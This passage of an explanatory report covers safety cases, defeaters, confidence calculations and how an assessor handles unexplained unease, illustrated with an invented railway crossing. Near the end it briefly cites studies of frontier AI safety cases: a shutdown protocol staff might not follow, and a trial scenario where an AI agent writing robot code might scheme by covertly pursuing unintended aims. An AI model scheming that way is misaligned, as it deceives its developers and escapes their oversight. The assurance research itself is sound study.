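# When Holistic Judgment Should Override a Structured Safety Argument

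## What is a safety case, and what counts as overriding one?

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator of a British nuclear site needs one for any operation that may affect safety, and a supplier of railway signalling needs one before a railway will accept the equipment. The system's developer writes the case, and a separate assessor reviews it and accepts or rejects it. Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case", which covers security and other properties as well as safety.

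An assessor is supposed to follow the argument, approving the system if the case is sound and returning the case to its author if it is faulty. Sometimes, though, an assessor finds nothing wrong with the case and still doubts that the system is safe, or finds the case wanting and approves the system anyway. The decision then rests on a holistic judgment, meaning a verdict on the system or the case as a whole that nobody has derived step by step from the written argument. It is hard to say whether such a judgment should ever prevail, and on what terms, partly because the written argument depends on judgment too.

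### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, a guide by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Its sample claim is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence for this claim could include engineering calculations, experimental results and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning for why, under stated assumptions, the evidence justifies believing the claim.

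*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes a hierarchy of steps leading up to a top claim that states the property at issue. Each step justifies one local claim from evidence, lower claims or both. Some developers write the argument in prose and others draw it as boxes and arrows. ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on any particular notation.

In an invented example, which this report also uses for later questions, a company has built a controller for a railway level crossing, where a road runs across the track. The controller detects an approaching train, switches on the warning lights, lowers the barriers and raises them again when the train has gone. The company's top claim is that the crossing, with this controller, is acceptably safe to open to traffic. Three claims support it: the company has identified all the hazards (the conditions that can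 lead to an accident), a safeguard controls each of them, and the software has passed its tests. The evidence consists of the records of the hazard search, a log that pairs every hazard with its safeguard, and the test reports.

*Near miss between a passenger train and cars at Norwich Road* (2020), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a level crossing in Norfolk where the controller sends a low-voltage signal along the rails. An approaching train's wheels connect the two rails and shorten the circuit. The controller calculates the train's speed and distance from the rate of this change, so that it can close the road a set time before the train arrives. On 24 November 2019, the barriers rose in front of a passenger train and two cars drove across. The train reached the crossing less than half a second after the second car was clear. Contamination on the rails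 had caused poor electrical contact with the wheels, and the controller miscalculated the train's position. The signalling team that examined the crossing that evening found it working as designed. A safety case can therefore correctly show that the equipment works as designed without showing that the crossing is safe.

Safety arguments are generally not proofs. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, sets out the logic that most of them contain: the developer identified hazards adequately, and every identified hazard is under acceptable control, so all hazards are under acceptable control. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because an adequate search can still miss a hazard. Logicians call such an argument inductive. A developer can make the conclusion follow strictly by strengthening the first premise to "we have identified all the hazards", but Graydon points out that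 this only moves the uncertainty into that premise. The level-crossing company has done this. Its conclusion about hazards follows strictly from its claims, but the first claim is uncertain because the evidence for it is a record of a careful search.

Logic provides a test of soundness for strict proofs, but Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed method for assessing inductive arguments. An assessor who accepts a safety case has therefore already used some judgment beyond what any rule could settle.

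### Who writes a case and who assesses it

In the nuclear industry, the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the site, writes the safety case. The site licence requires it to produce an adequate case and also requires periodic review, typically every ten years. The dutyholder owns the case and is meant to be its main user. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced the current guide, which replaced two older ones. This was part of an effort to make cases help people run a plant again, after too many had become paperwork for the regulator.

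An author who wants to operate the system has an interest in concluding that it is safe. The ONR guide reproduces the findings of Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. He found that poor safety cases commonly set out to argue that a platform was safe, when their authors should have been asking why its hazards might make it unsafe. This is one good reason to have a second reader who has nothing to gain from approval.

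*LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating the review of safety cases, reports safety researcher Tim Kelly's criterion that a certification authority accepts a case if it has no major flaws in reasoning and no major weaknesses in evidence. On that view, the assessor's job is to look for such faults.

CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the European standard for railway signalling electronics, has a broader conception. Under its definitions, as worded in the November 2024 draft, an independent safety assessment must determine whether the product meets its specified safety requirements and judge whether it is suitable, in terms of safety, for its intended use. The safety case only has to demonstrate compliance with the specified requirements. A safety case can therefore demonstrate everything it has to and still leave the assessor's second question open, for instance because the requirements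 left something out. Yet the standard also defines safety approval as a status that an authority grants once the product has met pre-determined conditions, and it lays down no approval process. It provides for the assessor's overall judgment but doesn't settle what happens when that judgment conflicts with the conditions.

Rail practice often separates the assessor, who gives an opinion, from the safety authority, which authorises operation. For overrides, this split matters less than who has the power to approve or refuse, and "assessor" can mean whoever holds that power. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for AI systems in which that person accepts or rejects the top claim and writes a sentencing statement, which gives the verdict and the grounds for it.

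Formal requirements for safety cases are strongest in Britain. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and names defence, nuclear power and rail as sectors where a new system needs a case before approval. The defence standard, quoted in ASEMS's guidance for Ministry of Defence projects, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". Developers of trial automated vehicles work to a similar definition, and some AI developers now write safety cases too. Commercial aircraft software instead follows guidelines known as DO-178C, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software but, as Rushby notes, give no explicit rationale for why meeting them is enough. The main novelty of a safety case is that it provides this rationale.

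Nobody has shown that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for their value poor. They found little beyond interviews, literature reviews and accounts of individual projects, though they add that this doesn't prove the method ineffective, since most safety activities are just as hard to evaluate. The weak evidence matters for overrides because an assessor who departs from a safety case can't consult a known error rate, as a doctor might be able to with a well-studied blood test.

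### What a case does with judgment

Strigini (2004), in the short position paper *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, argues that a safety case exists largely to "redirect dependence on judgement to issues on which we can trust this judgement". This account is more modest and more convincing than the natural assumption that a written argument replaces expert judgment.

Strigini gives the example of a regulator who must decide on a system that has to be extraordinarily reliable. Test operation cannot run long enough to demonstrate such reliability, and mathematical proofs leave out certain aspects of the system, so each kind of evidence falls short even when none of it counts against the system. The regulator must still give a simple answer, and so must judge how much confidence a good development process adds and how much trouble-free testing adds to that. Often no science connects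 these things to the probability of an accident, so people rely on expert judgment, which in practice means accepting a claim because they trust the person who makes it.

Expert judgment varies widely in scope. An expert may estimate a single quantity for which nobody has data, such as the probability of a certain failure, or may review all the evidence and conclude that the system is safe. The second kind of judgment substitutes for missing scientific knowledge or for a complex argument that nobody has written. Outsiders cannot audit it, and the experts themselves may not know what rules they are applying. Strigini observes that if they could state those rules in full, the safety case would rest on the rules and would not need to appeal to judgment.

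Writing the argument down breaks the large question into smaller ones, some of which people can answer reliably. It is much easier to judge whether a test covers two trains approaching from opposite directions than to judge by unaided intuition whether a crossing is safe. A good case therefore moves judgment to easier questions, but it does not remove the need for judgment. Somebody must still judge that the test report answers the question about the two trains. If every such act of acceptance needed its own explicit argument, and that argument another, no case could ever be finished.

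Strigini doubted that cases achieve this in practice. In Strigini's experience, people who explicitly invoked expert judgment about dependability usually did so to support claims about hard issues. Relevant experience and a record of accurate judgments in similar circumstances would be a sound reason to trust the expert, but cases did not commonly give such a reason. ONR's 2026 guide still lists expert judgment invoked "without sufficient rigour and challenge" among the symptoms of a poor case.

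More mathematics does not remove the difficulty either. Strigini and colleagues tried expressing experts' reasoning as Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that use probabilities to link uncertain statements. Small networks helped expose mistakes, but people tended to build ones too complex for them to check or even understand, and results that everyone knew were untrustworthy still influenced decisions. Someone still has to judge whether the formal model fits the real system, because the model itself cannot establish that.

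### What counts as an override

An override is a decision that departs from what the structured argument alone would support. To recognise one, an observer has to know both the verdict the assessor gave and the verdict the argument would have received under the ordinary rule of acceptance, such as Kelly's. In an override to stop, the assessor withholds approval although the argument has passed review, and in an override to proceed, the assessor grants approval although the argument is incomplete or has failed review. Both kinds return the decision to the broad, unaided judgment that, on Strigini's account, the safety case was there to relieve. That is a reason for suspicion, though hardly a conclusive one, because every acceptance involves some judgment that the argument is good enough.

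Many refusals follow from the safety argument itself, so they are not overrides. Suppose the assessor of the level crossing notices that the test reports cover an earlier version of the software than the one in the controller. The claim about testing has lost its support, so the case fails review. The assessor has raised an ordinary objection by identifying a faulty step and giving a reason (specialists call such a reason a defeater), and the company knows it needs to test the right version. If the assessor refused because of doubt alone, the company would have nothing to repair.

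I think most assessors would draw the line at whether the assessor can give a reason, and the definition draws it there too. An assessor who calls the hazard search unconvincing but can't say what is wrong with it has identified which part of the case they doubt, but has not yet made an objection.

An expert also doesn't override a safety case by supplying a judgment that the argument needs. Suppose the crossing's train detector is too new to have a failure record, so the company asks an experienced engineer to estimate its failure rate and includes the estimate in the case, along with the grounds for it. The estimate may be wrong, but because it has a definite place in the argument, a reviewer can challenge it and work out what would follow if the true rate were ten times higher. Even a very broad judgment, such as a panel's overall opinion, can be part of a case if the author openly offers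 it as support for a claim. A judgment, whether broad or narrow, is an override only if it displaces the argument's conclusion.

An assessor can approve a project with known gaps and still be applying the method. ONR's guide allows a project to move to its next stage with unresolved issues if the dutyholder justifies going ahead and has a plan to resolve them. Approval becomes an override to proceed when the method has no such provision, or when the assessor approves the project without the required justification. For example, if the level-crossing company had no test reports and the assessor approved the controller because the company had always done good work, the assessor would clearly be overriding the method.

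The actual assessor of the invented crossing faces the opposite situation. The hazard search was thorough by industry standards, every hazard in the log has a safeguard, and the test reports match the installed software. Each step of the argument passes review, and the case is acceptable under Kelly's criterion. The assessor, who has reviewed crossings for many years, is still uneasy about this one but cannot point to anything wrong in the case. Refusing to sign on that unease alone, when the argument supports signing, would be an override to stop.

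## How do assurance methods record doubts about an argument?

Some assurance methods would let the assessor of the level crossing write a doubt into the safety case itself before deciding whether to sign. The company must then answer the doubt before the case is complete. One of the most developed of these methods is Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and have revised several times since. The method works well, but much less so when nobody can yet say what the doubt is about.

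### Soundness and the stopping rule

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat the argument in a safety case almost as a logical proof. They want every step to be deductive, so that its conclusion follows strictly from the claims below it. They distrust inductive steps because such a step is either a fallacy or lacks a claim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Graydon's point that strengthening a premise only moves the uncertainty still applies, but they move it deliberately. Each step can have a side-claim that states the conditions under which the step holds, so reviewers know where to look for the uncertainty. In the level-crossing case, the step from "a safeguard controls every hazard in the log" to "all hazards are under control" would have the side-claim that the log lists every hazard. The company would support this side-claim with evidence that competent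 people had followed an accepted method of hazard analysis.

Software can check that the pieces of the argument connect and that every claim has support. People must judge whether the written justification for each step is convincing and whether the evidence is strong enough. An argument that passes all these checks is sound.

For evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby separate what somebody measured from what the measurement means. "The barriers stayed down in 500 simulated train passages" is a measurement. "The software keeps the barriers down for every train" is the claim the company needs, and getting from one to the other takes a theory of testing. To weigh the evidence, an assessor compares how probable it would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. One measure of this is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

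log [ P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false) ]

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with invented probabilities in which correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the software is correct by only about three. The tests are weak evidence partly because of the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a result counts as right. When Bloomfield and Rushby require a specification that is easier to test against, the pass rate for incorrect software falls to 13%.

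Assigning probabilities is optional and happens only after people have judged the argument sound. A probability expresses an assessor's degree of belief in a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities mainly to compare arguments for the same system and to decide how much evidence they can leave out for a less critical system.

The method also tells developers and assessors when to stop looking for doubts, which is when the justification is indefeasible, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible when people have considered and answered the reasonable doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no credible new information would change the decision. This falls short of certainty, and known doubts can remain if somebody has examined them and consciously accepted the risk. However, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) does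 not count a case as indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Nobody can rule out such doubts by reading the case, so calling it indefeasible means judging that the search has gone far enough. Read literally, the rule supports the uneasy assessor of the crossing, who is not confident that no doubts remain, but under the method the assessor should then try to identify the doubt.

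### A defeater at the level crossing

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a doubt becomes a defeater, a stated reason why part of the argument may be wrong. A developer or reviewer can begin by attaching a note as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" to a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Even if the doubt is vague, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, count as unsupported (which is different from false) until somebody has dealt with the doubt.

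Suppose the level-crossing company is still writing its case, and an engineer attaches such a doubt to the claim that a safeguard controls each hazard. One hazard in the log is that the barriers rise in front of a train, and the safeguard listed for it is the train detector. After reading the detector's records, the engineer can specify that rust or dirt on the rails may make the detector report a train's position wrongly, as happened at Norwich Road. The company can then investigate by building a small argument for the defeater, with its own evidence. It finds that every test of the detector used clean rails and that rust builds up on this line in winter because so few trains use it.

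The defeater was correct and the equipment is at fault, so the company has to change the equipment as well as the argument. Changing the argument would have been enough if the crossing had been safe and the case had left out the reason. The company adds an axle counter, which counts wheels into and out of the section of track without relying on electrical contact, and raises the barriers only when both devices show the track clear. It also adds a claim about the axle counter to the argument, with its own tests. The company then marks the defeater as addressed but leaves it in the case as a comment, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how it was resolved.

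If a train had passed every ten minutes all year round, the company might have countered the defeater with a second one, arguing that such frequent traffic keeps the rails clean. With good evidence for that, it could have rejected the first defeater and left the case unchanged. The company could also have accepted the defeater as a residual doubt, but only by showing that the risk was insignificant, which would be hard to do for a barrier that rises in front of a train.

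Sometimes a defeater exposes a fault in the top claim. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician installs a light, and the case for it covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring. The defeater is that these are not enough, because a light that works today may soon fail. Nobody had specified how long the light should last, so the developers have to rewrite the claim to include a period of future use.

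The main purpose of recording doubts is to counter confirmation bias, since people who have written a case tend to notice what supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to raise defeaters against their own work, and they expect an assessor to declare in the sentencing statement that he or she has actively explored doubts.

### Counting defeaters, or giving doubts their own argument

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, the software engineers who developed eliminative argumentation, build the whole argument out of defeaters. Using their method, the company would list the reasons why the crossing might be unsafe and eliminate them one by one, instead of setting out to support the claim that it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. They also cite successful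 uses on real systems, including the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as a count. If the company has listed twelve defeaters and eliminated eleven, its confidence is 11|12, read as "eleven out of twelve". They mean this as a measure of how much of the known work the company has done, not as a probability of 92%.

The count can mislead as a guide to safety. An engineer who discovers one more reason for concern turns a perfect 12|12 into 12|13, although the crossing is no more dangerous and the company now understands it better. A company that stopped looking early would keep its perfect score. A trivial defeater also adds as much to the count as a fatal one. Anyone who uses the count to decide on approval therefore has to judge separately how thorough the search was and how much the remaining defeaters matter.

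Assurance 2.0 also has the first of these problems. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer positive arguments, but they concede that a positive argument about hazards is partly negative. A company that argues from its hazard log is claiming only that it knows of no circumstances in which the crossing is unsafe.

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon, 2011) splits the case into two arguments. The safety argument sets out how the design controls the hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the evidence, assumptions and inferences in the safety argument, and records any known shortcomings in them. Links between the two show which part of the safety argument each reason concerns. The level-crossing company would put "a safeguard controls each hazard" in the safety argument, and would explain in the confidence argument why its search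 team was competent and what the search could not cover. In Assurance 2.0, much of that explanation would sit beside the relevant step, as support for a side-claim.

Recording doubts separately from the safety argument makes the argument shorter and easier to follow, because writers no longer interrupt it to defend their sources. But a hurried reader can then read the whole argument without seeing any of the doubts. Whether writers record doubts separately or within the argument, someone must be able to identify which part of it each doubt concerns.

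### Putting a number on confidence

Early versions of Assurance 2.0 offered assessors a single figure for how far to trust a case. The method calculated confidence in each claim by multiplying together the confidence in everything directly beneath it. Bloomfield and Rushby show that this product shrinks quickly. A claim that needs four others, each held with 99% confidence, gets 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 96%. A claim that needs four of those gets 85%, one at the next level up gets 52%, and one at the level above that gets 7%. A developer could therefore raise the score by deleting part of the argument, although the rest would usually no longer be sound. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby added a note that they no longer recommended the calculation for general use.

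Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve other methods and found that all of them could produce implausible results. They altered the inventors' own examples and checked whether the results still made sense. Most of the methods relied on either Bayesian belief networks or Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor assign some belief to "don't know" as well as to yes and no.

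Some of the failures concerned exactly the kind of doubt that matters in a safety case. In one example, the claim that a system was safe rested on the elimination of two hazards and on the completeness of the hazard list. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Resulting confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
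| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% |

In one example, an engineer who was almost certain that the list was missing a hazard would still have got 86% confidence in safety from the method. In another, nineteen strong claims hid the weakness of a twentieth. Graydon and Holloway also noticed that the inventors had generally illustrated their methods with examples, without testing them by experiment or against historical cases. They concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for decisions about critical systems. Many practitioners are also sceptical of these methods.

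Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody should calculate confidence until people have judged the argument sound, and that no competent person would accept a hazard list in which they had 0.01% confidence. Their replacement method also multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim, so in the same example 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% confidence in safety. This answers the counterexamples, but most of the protection comes from people's judgment before the calculation. A method that handles every known counterexample can still produce figures that don't match how often systems turn out to be safe.

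The replacement method has different formulas for different relations between claims. If tests and a separate analysis of the code independently support the same claim, the method multiplies the doubts, so doubts of 5% and 10% leave a doubt of 0.5%. If the claim needs all of its supports, the method adds the doubts. For three supporting claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas give results from 55% to 99.7%, so someone has to judge which relation holds before the result is meaningful.

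Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the earlier version of Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case meant to show that an AI system lacked the ability to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. One hypothetical branch claimed that the developer could take the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, by detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within another five and switching the system off within one more. They attached a defeater to the claim about switching the system off, citing evidence that staff would not follow the emergency protocol under pressure.

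They estimated their confidence in the three stages at 48%, 81% and 56%. Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the figures and found that multiplying them was correct in this case, because each stage depends on the success of the one before. This gives about 22%.

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from the confidence a decision-maker might want. For 95% confidence in a fragment with only seven components, each component needed 99.3%, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures in estimates about uncertain future events, and a full safety case has many more components. They cautioned that the result assumes the claim depends on every component, and that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

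To make the estimates repeatable, Barrett and colleagues replaced human experts with language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and the exercise was most useful for focusing attention on the argument. Barrett and colleagues found that producing the numbers could improve a safety case even when the numbers were hard to defend. They also recommended that people from outside the company search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

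### Adding up the doubts that remain

Some defeaters remain despite every effort to remove them. The revised level-crossing case covers a failure of either the rail-contact detector or the axle counter, but not of both at once. The company may judge a double failure so unlikely that it accepts the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby then require an assessment of the risk, which combines the likelihood that the doubt is justified with the worst that could follow if it is. They grade the doubt by comparing that risk with a threshold for concern.

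A significant doubt exceeds the threshold on its own. It cannot stay in the case as a residual doubt, so the developer must remove it or reduce the risk. A minor doubt falls below the threshold, but many minor doubts together might exceed it. A doubt is negligible if even many doubts of the same kind would together stay below the threshold.

Minor doubts are the easiest to mishandle because they can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of static analysis, in which a tool examines program code without running it. The tool raises alarms that it cannot settle, and engineers review them by hand and dismiss those they judge false, possibly by mistake. If the threshold were a 1% chance of a dangerous fault and each dismissal carried a 0.05% chance, ten dismissals would add up to at most 0.5%. A hundred could add up to as much as 5%, and the company would then need a better tool or a different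 kind of check. An assessor who looked at the alarms one at a time would miss this, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording small but systematic doubts about evidence as residual doubts in their own right. For now, they leave both the threshold and the grading to "best-efforts expert review".

Bloomfield and Rushby also derive an upper limit on the chance that the top claim is false. The reasoning starts from an ideal argument: no step has a gap, the evidence establishes what the developer says it does, and every step applies to the system in question. The top claim of such an argument must be true. If the top claim is false, then, at least one of the following has happened:

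- A step has a gap, so its lower claims could all be true and its conclusion false. Doubts about this are deductiveness doubts.
- Some evidence fails to establish its claim. Doubts about this are evidential doubts.
- A step has no logical gap, but its justification does not hold for this system. Doubts about this are interior doubts.

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. Therefore:

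P(top claim false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Bloomfield and Rushby derive this result in more steps. They split the probability by whether the argument is deductive, then by whether it is valid and sound, and replace unknown factors with 1, the largest possible probability.

For the crossing, suppose the company estimates a 1% chance that both detectors will fail together (a deductiveness doubt), a 2% chance that the hazard search missed something (an evidential doubt), and a 0.5% chance that the reasoning from simulated trains to real ones does not hold at this site (an interior doubt). The chance that the top claim is false is then at most 3.5%. It may well be lower, since the doubts may overlap and a faulty argument can still have a true conclusion. The company may accept an interior doubt if the justification for a step is only slightly weak,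 but Bloomfield and Rushby insist on an investigation if anyone suspects that the step is wrong.

The derivation replaces everything that could go wrong with the doubts that somebody has written down. This is valid only if, in Bloomfield and Rushby's words, "we have correctly identified all residual doubts". Suppose traffic queuing for a nearby junction can trap cars on the track, and there is a 10% chance that this makes the crossing unsafe. Suppose also that nobody at the company has noticed, and that the 2% for missed hazards does not cover it. The true upper limit is then 13.5%, but the safety case still shows 3.5%. An assessor could not discover the difference by checking the calculation, however carefully.

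A developer can record an unstated doubt by adding a claim labelled "something missing here". In a footnote to their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby mention that a residual doubt may represent a concern that nobody can locate more precisely. The assessor of the crossing could therefore record the unease, but grading it would be harder, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of a fault that nobody can describe. Since the worst consequence at a level crossing is a collision, a cautious assessor would have to grade the doubt as significant, and it could not remain in an accepted case. A more relaxed assessor, with no better grounds, could call it minor and sign the case.

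## What should an assessor do with unease that has no stated reason?

A sensible first step for an uneasy assessor is to find out what the unease is about. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed a procedure for doing this. The procedure is part of a longer document, developed from the sentencing statement, in which the assessor explains and defends the verdict.

### The sentencing statement

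Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that every assessment end with a sentencing statement. The assessor does not repeat the developers' work but has to be sure that they have done it, and the sentencing statement is the assessor's own short case for that conclusion. It begins with the verdict. The assessor judges the system adequately safe, judges it unsafe, or writes that "the case is insufficient to make a judgment". Under a series of suggested headings, the assessor then declares that he or she:

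- understands the context of the decision and how much depends on it
- understands the system
- finds a clear line of reasoning from the evidence to the claim
- finds the evidence sufficient, or insufficient, for a decision
- has actively explored doubts
- has identified what evidence could disprove the conclusion
- has considered biases and fallacies.

The uneasy assessor of the level crossing could honestly write something under each heading. But calling the crossing "adequately safe" would misreport what the assessor believes, and calling it "unsafe" would claim knowledge the assessor doesn't have. The remaining option is to find the case insufficient, which has the advantage of judging the case and not the crossing. The company will then ask what the case is missing, and the assessor can't yet say.

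### Unease as a reason to search

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, extended the sentencing statement into what he calls a Personal Understanding Statement. He worried that safety documents, increasingly written with the help of automated tools, can look coherent even when nobody who relies on them understands the system. Reviewers may not notice their own lack of understanding. People often believe they understand how a complex thing works until someone asks them to explain it step by step, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

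Bloomfield takes his account of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. In her view, people understand a subject when they have an account of it that fits the evidence, whose parts support one another, and that they can use to reason and act. Coherence alone is not enough, because people can make a false account coherent by ignoring much of what they would normally consider. An assessor who knows many crossings might therefore sense, before being able to say what is wrong, that a tidy case fits badly with everything else they know. Bloomfield wants reviewers to examine "any felt unease, tension, or lack of fit" because it may come from an unexamined assumption. This is a reason to take unease seriously, but he gives no figures for how often it is justified.

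Barrett and colleagues made this into a rule. An assessor who feels uneasy about a case starts a directed search for pathological coherence, meaning coherence that the authors of the case achieved by ignoring or suppressing something they should have considered. If the unease survives the investigation, it becomes a defeater. If it dissolves, the assessor records it as resolved. The search uses a set of prompts, which in plain words are:

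- Have the authors left out awkward facts?
- Have they admitted doubts in one place and then made sure that these change nothing overall?
- Have they considered alternative explanations seriously?
- Does the case hang together only because they drew the boundary of the system narrowly?
- Have they reported the views of dissenting experts, or smoothed them away?
- Have they explained anomalies away too easily?

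A reviewer who checks an argument step by step examines what it includes. These prompts are mostly about what it may leave out, which is a more likely source of unease when every step has already passed review.

### What the assessor does not understand

The main claim of a Personal Understanding Statement is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", which the assessor supports with a small safety case that other people can challenge. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for facing this decision rather than another. Those reasons are easy to forget, because an assessor could understand everything about the new crossing controller and never ask whether the railway should build a bridge instead.

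For each subject, the assessor has to show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict how it would behave under change, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for these abilities. In one, the assessor explains the argument to a colleague, who must then be able to restate it. In another, an expert plants errors in an analysis and the assessor tries to find them. Nobody can master every part of a large case, so the assessor may rely on someone else's understanding, but has to say so and give grounds for trusting that person.

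The assessor also keeps a register of what he or she does not grasp, and answers two questions about each entry:

1. Do I grasp this? (Not at all, its role only, partially or fully.)
2. Does my decision depend on grasping it?

Suppose the assessor of the crossing cannot explain how the train detector turns an electrical signal into a speed, but knows how accurate the speeds are. The decision depends only on the accuracy, so the assessor can record the gap and move on. Not understanding why the company thinks its hazard log is complete would be more serious, because the conclusion depends on that. The assessor would then have to find out why, rely on somebody else and state the reasons for doing so, or decline to decide.

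Barrett and colleagues treat the register and the rule for unease as separate parts of the statement, but the two work well together. The register entries that an assessor understands poorly but cannot do without are obvious places to start looking for the source of the unease. Sometimes the assessor will find that the unease came from not understanding the case, and that nothing is wrong with the crossing.

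### The search at the level crossing

The crossing assessor's register has one such entry, the completeness of the hazard log. According to the safety case, competent people followed an accepted method, and this is true. The assessor works through the prompts and stops at the one about dissenting experts. The log contains no hazard that one engineer proposed and another rejected, and no disagreement about a safeguard. All the entries have the same form and nearly the same wording. The assessor asks for the working papers and learns that one team produced the entire log by filling in a template the company had used for its earlier crossings.

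The assessor now recognises that every entry in the log, which had looked like the result of many separate checks, depended on the same people and the same list of headings. If the template has no heading for some kind of hazard, the log will omit it and look just as thorough. A tidy log is therefore almost as likely when a hazard is missing as when none is, which makes it weak evidence of completeness by the measure Bloomfield and Rushby use. The assessor can write down a defeater: the claim that the company has identified all the hazards rests on a single search, and its template may have left out a kind of hazard.

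The assessor has not found a missing hazard, and the crossing may be safe. But the company can now test the defeater by asking a second team, who have not seen the template, to search for hazards from the beginning, and then comparing the two logs. Any new hazard will need a safeguard, while finding none is evidence against the defeater. An assessor who declines to sign in the meantime is no longer overriding the argument, because one of its claims has lost its support.

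The assessor might instead have realised that the case resembled one for another crossing, where a badly placed warning light had confused drivers, and then seen from the drawings that the lights here were well placed. The unease would have gone away, and the assessor would have recorded both the resemblance and the check.

Searching a safety case for the source of unease can make the unease look better founded than it is. Anyone who searches a long safety case for faults will probably find one, and an assessor who already wants to refuse can cite it as the reason. The fault still deserves an answer on its merits, whatever prompted the search. To find out whether the fault caused the unease, the assessor can check whether the unease goes away once the company has fixed the fault.

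### Can anyone answer a challenge that has no reason?

The company could object that it cannot defend itself against a feeling. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) drew on 46 papers to design a standard form for documenting defeaters. They cite Assurance 2.0 for the position that nobody can meaningfully evaluate or rebut a challenge without an explicit rationale and stated assumptions. They also want a rationale to prevent frivolous challenges. Several defeaters they found in the literature were too general to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". Anyone could raise that against any system, and no evidence would remove it.

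This is a good objection to refusing approval because of unease, but a much weaker one to starting a search because of it. A few days of extra reading need less justification than a refusal, since the company doesn't have to rebut an assessor's decision to read the working papers. It does have to answer questions and wait, so the search can't go on forever.

An assessor can also specify only part of a doubt. Gohar and colleagues' form has separate fields for the part of the case in doubt, the source of the doubt, the expertise of whoever raised it, the rationale and the severity. Before the search, the crossing assessor could have named the hazard log, described long experience of reviewing crossings, and left the rationale and severity blank. The company could not have written a rebuttal from this, but it would have known where to look.

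An assessor who cannot explain their unease may still be able to say what evidence would resolve it. In one of their tests, Barrett and colleagues require the decision-maker to state what evidence would change the recommendation in either direction. They do not connect this test with unease, but it answers much of the objection. If the assessor says, "I would sign if an independent team searched for hazards and found nothing new," the company has a definite task, and other people can judge whether the demand is reasonable. An assessor who cannot think of any evidence that would remove the unease has a reason to distrust it.

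The objection still applies to one part of the rule. Barrett and colleagues treat unease as a defeater if it "survives investigation", but they do not say whether this means that the investigation found a reason or that it found none and the assessor is still uneasy. In the first case, as at the crossing, the defeater is an ordinary one. In the second, it has no rationale, and Gohar and colleagues say nobody can evaluate such a defeater.

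### What the trials covered

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios over twelve weeks. A team of four played the expert who writes the case and the person who makes the decision, supported by a team leader and by Bloomfield, who had devised the method. In the main scenario, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. The team considered the risk that the agent would make mistakes or scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend. The other scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligent AI.

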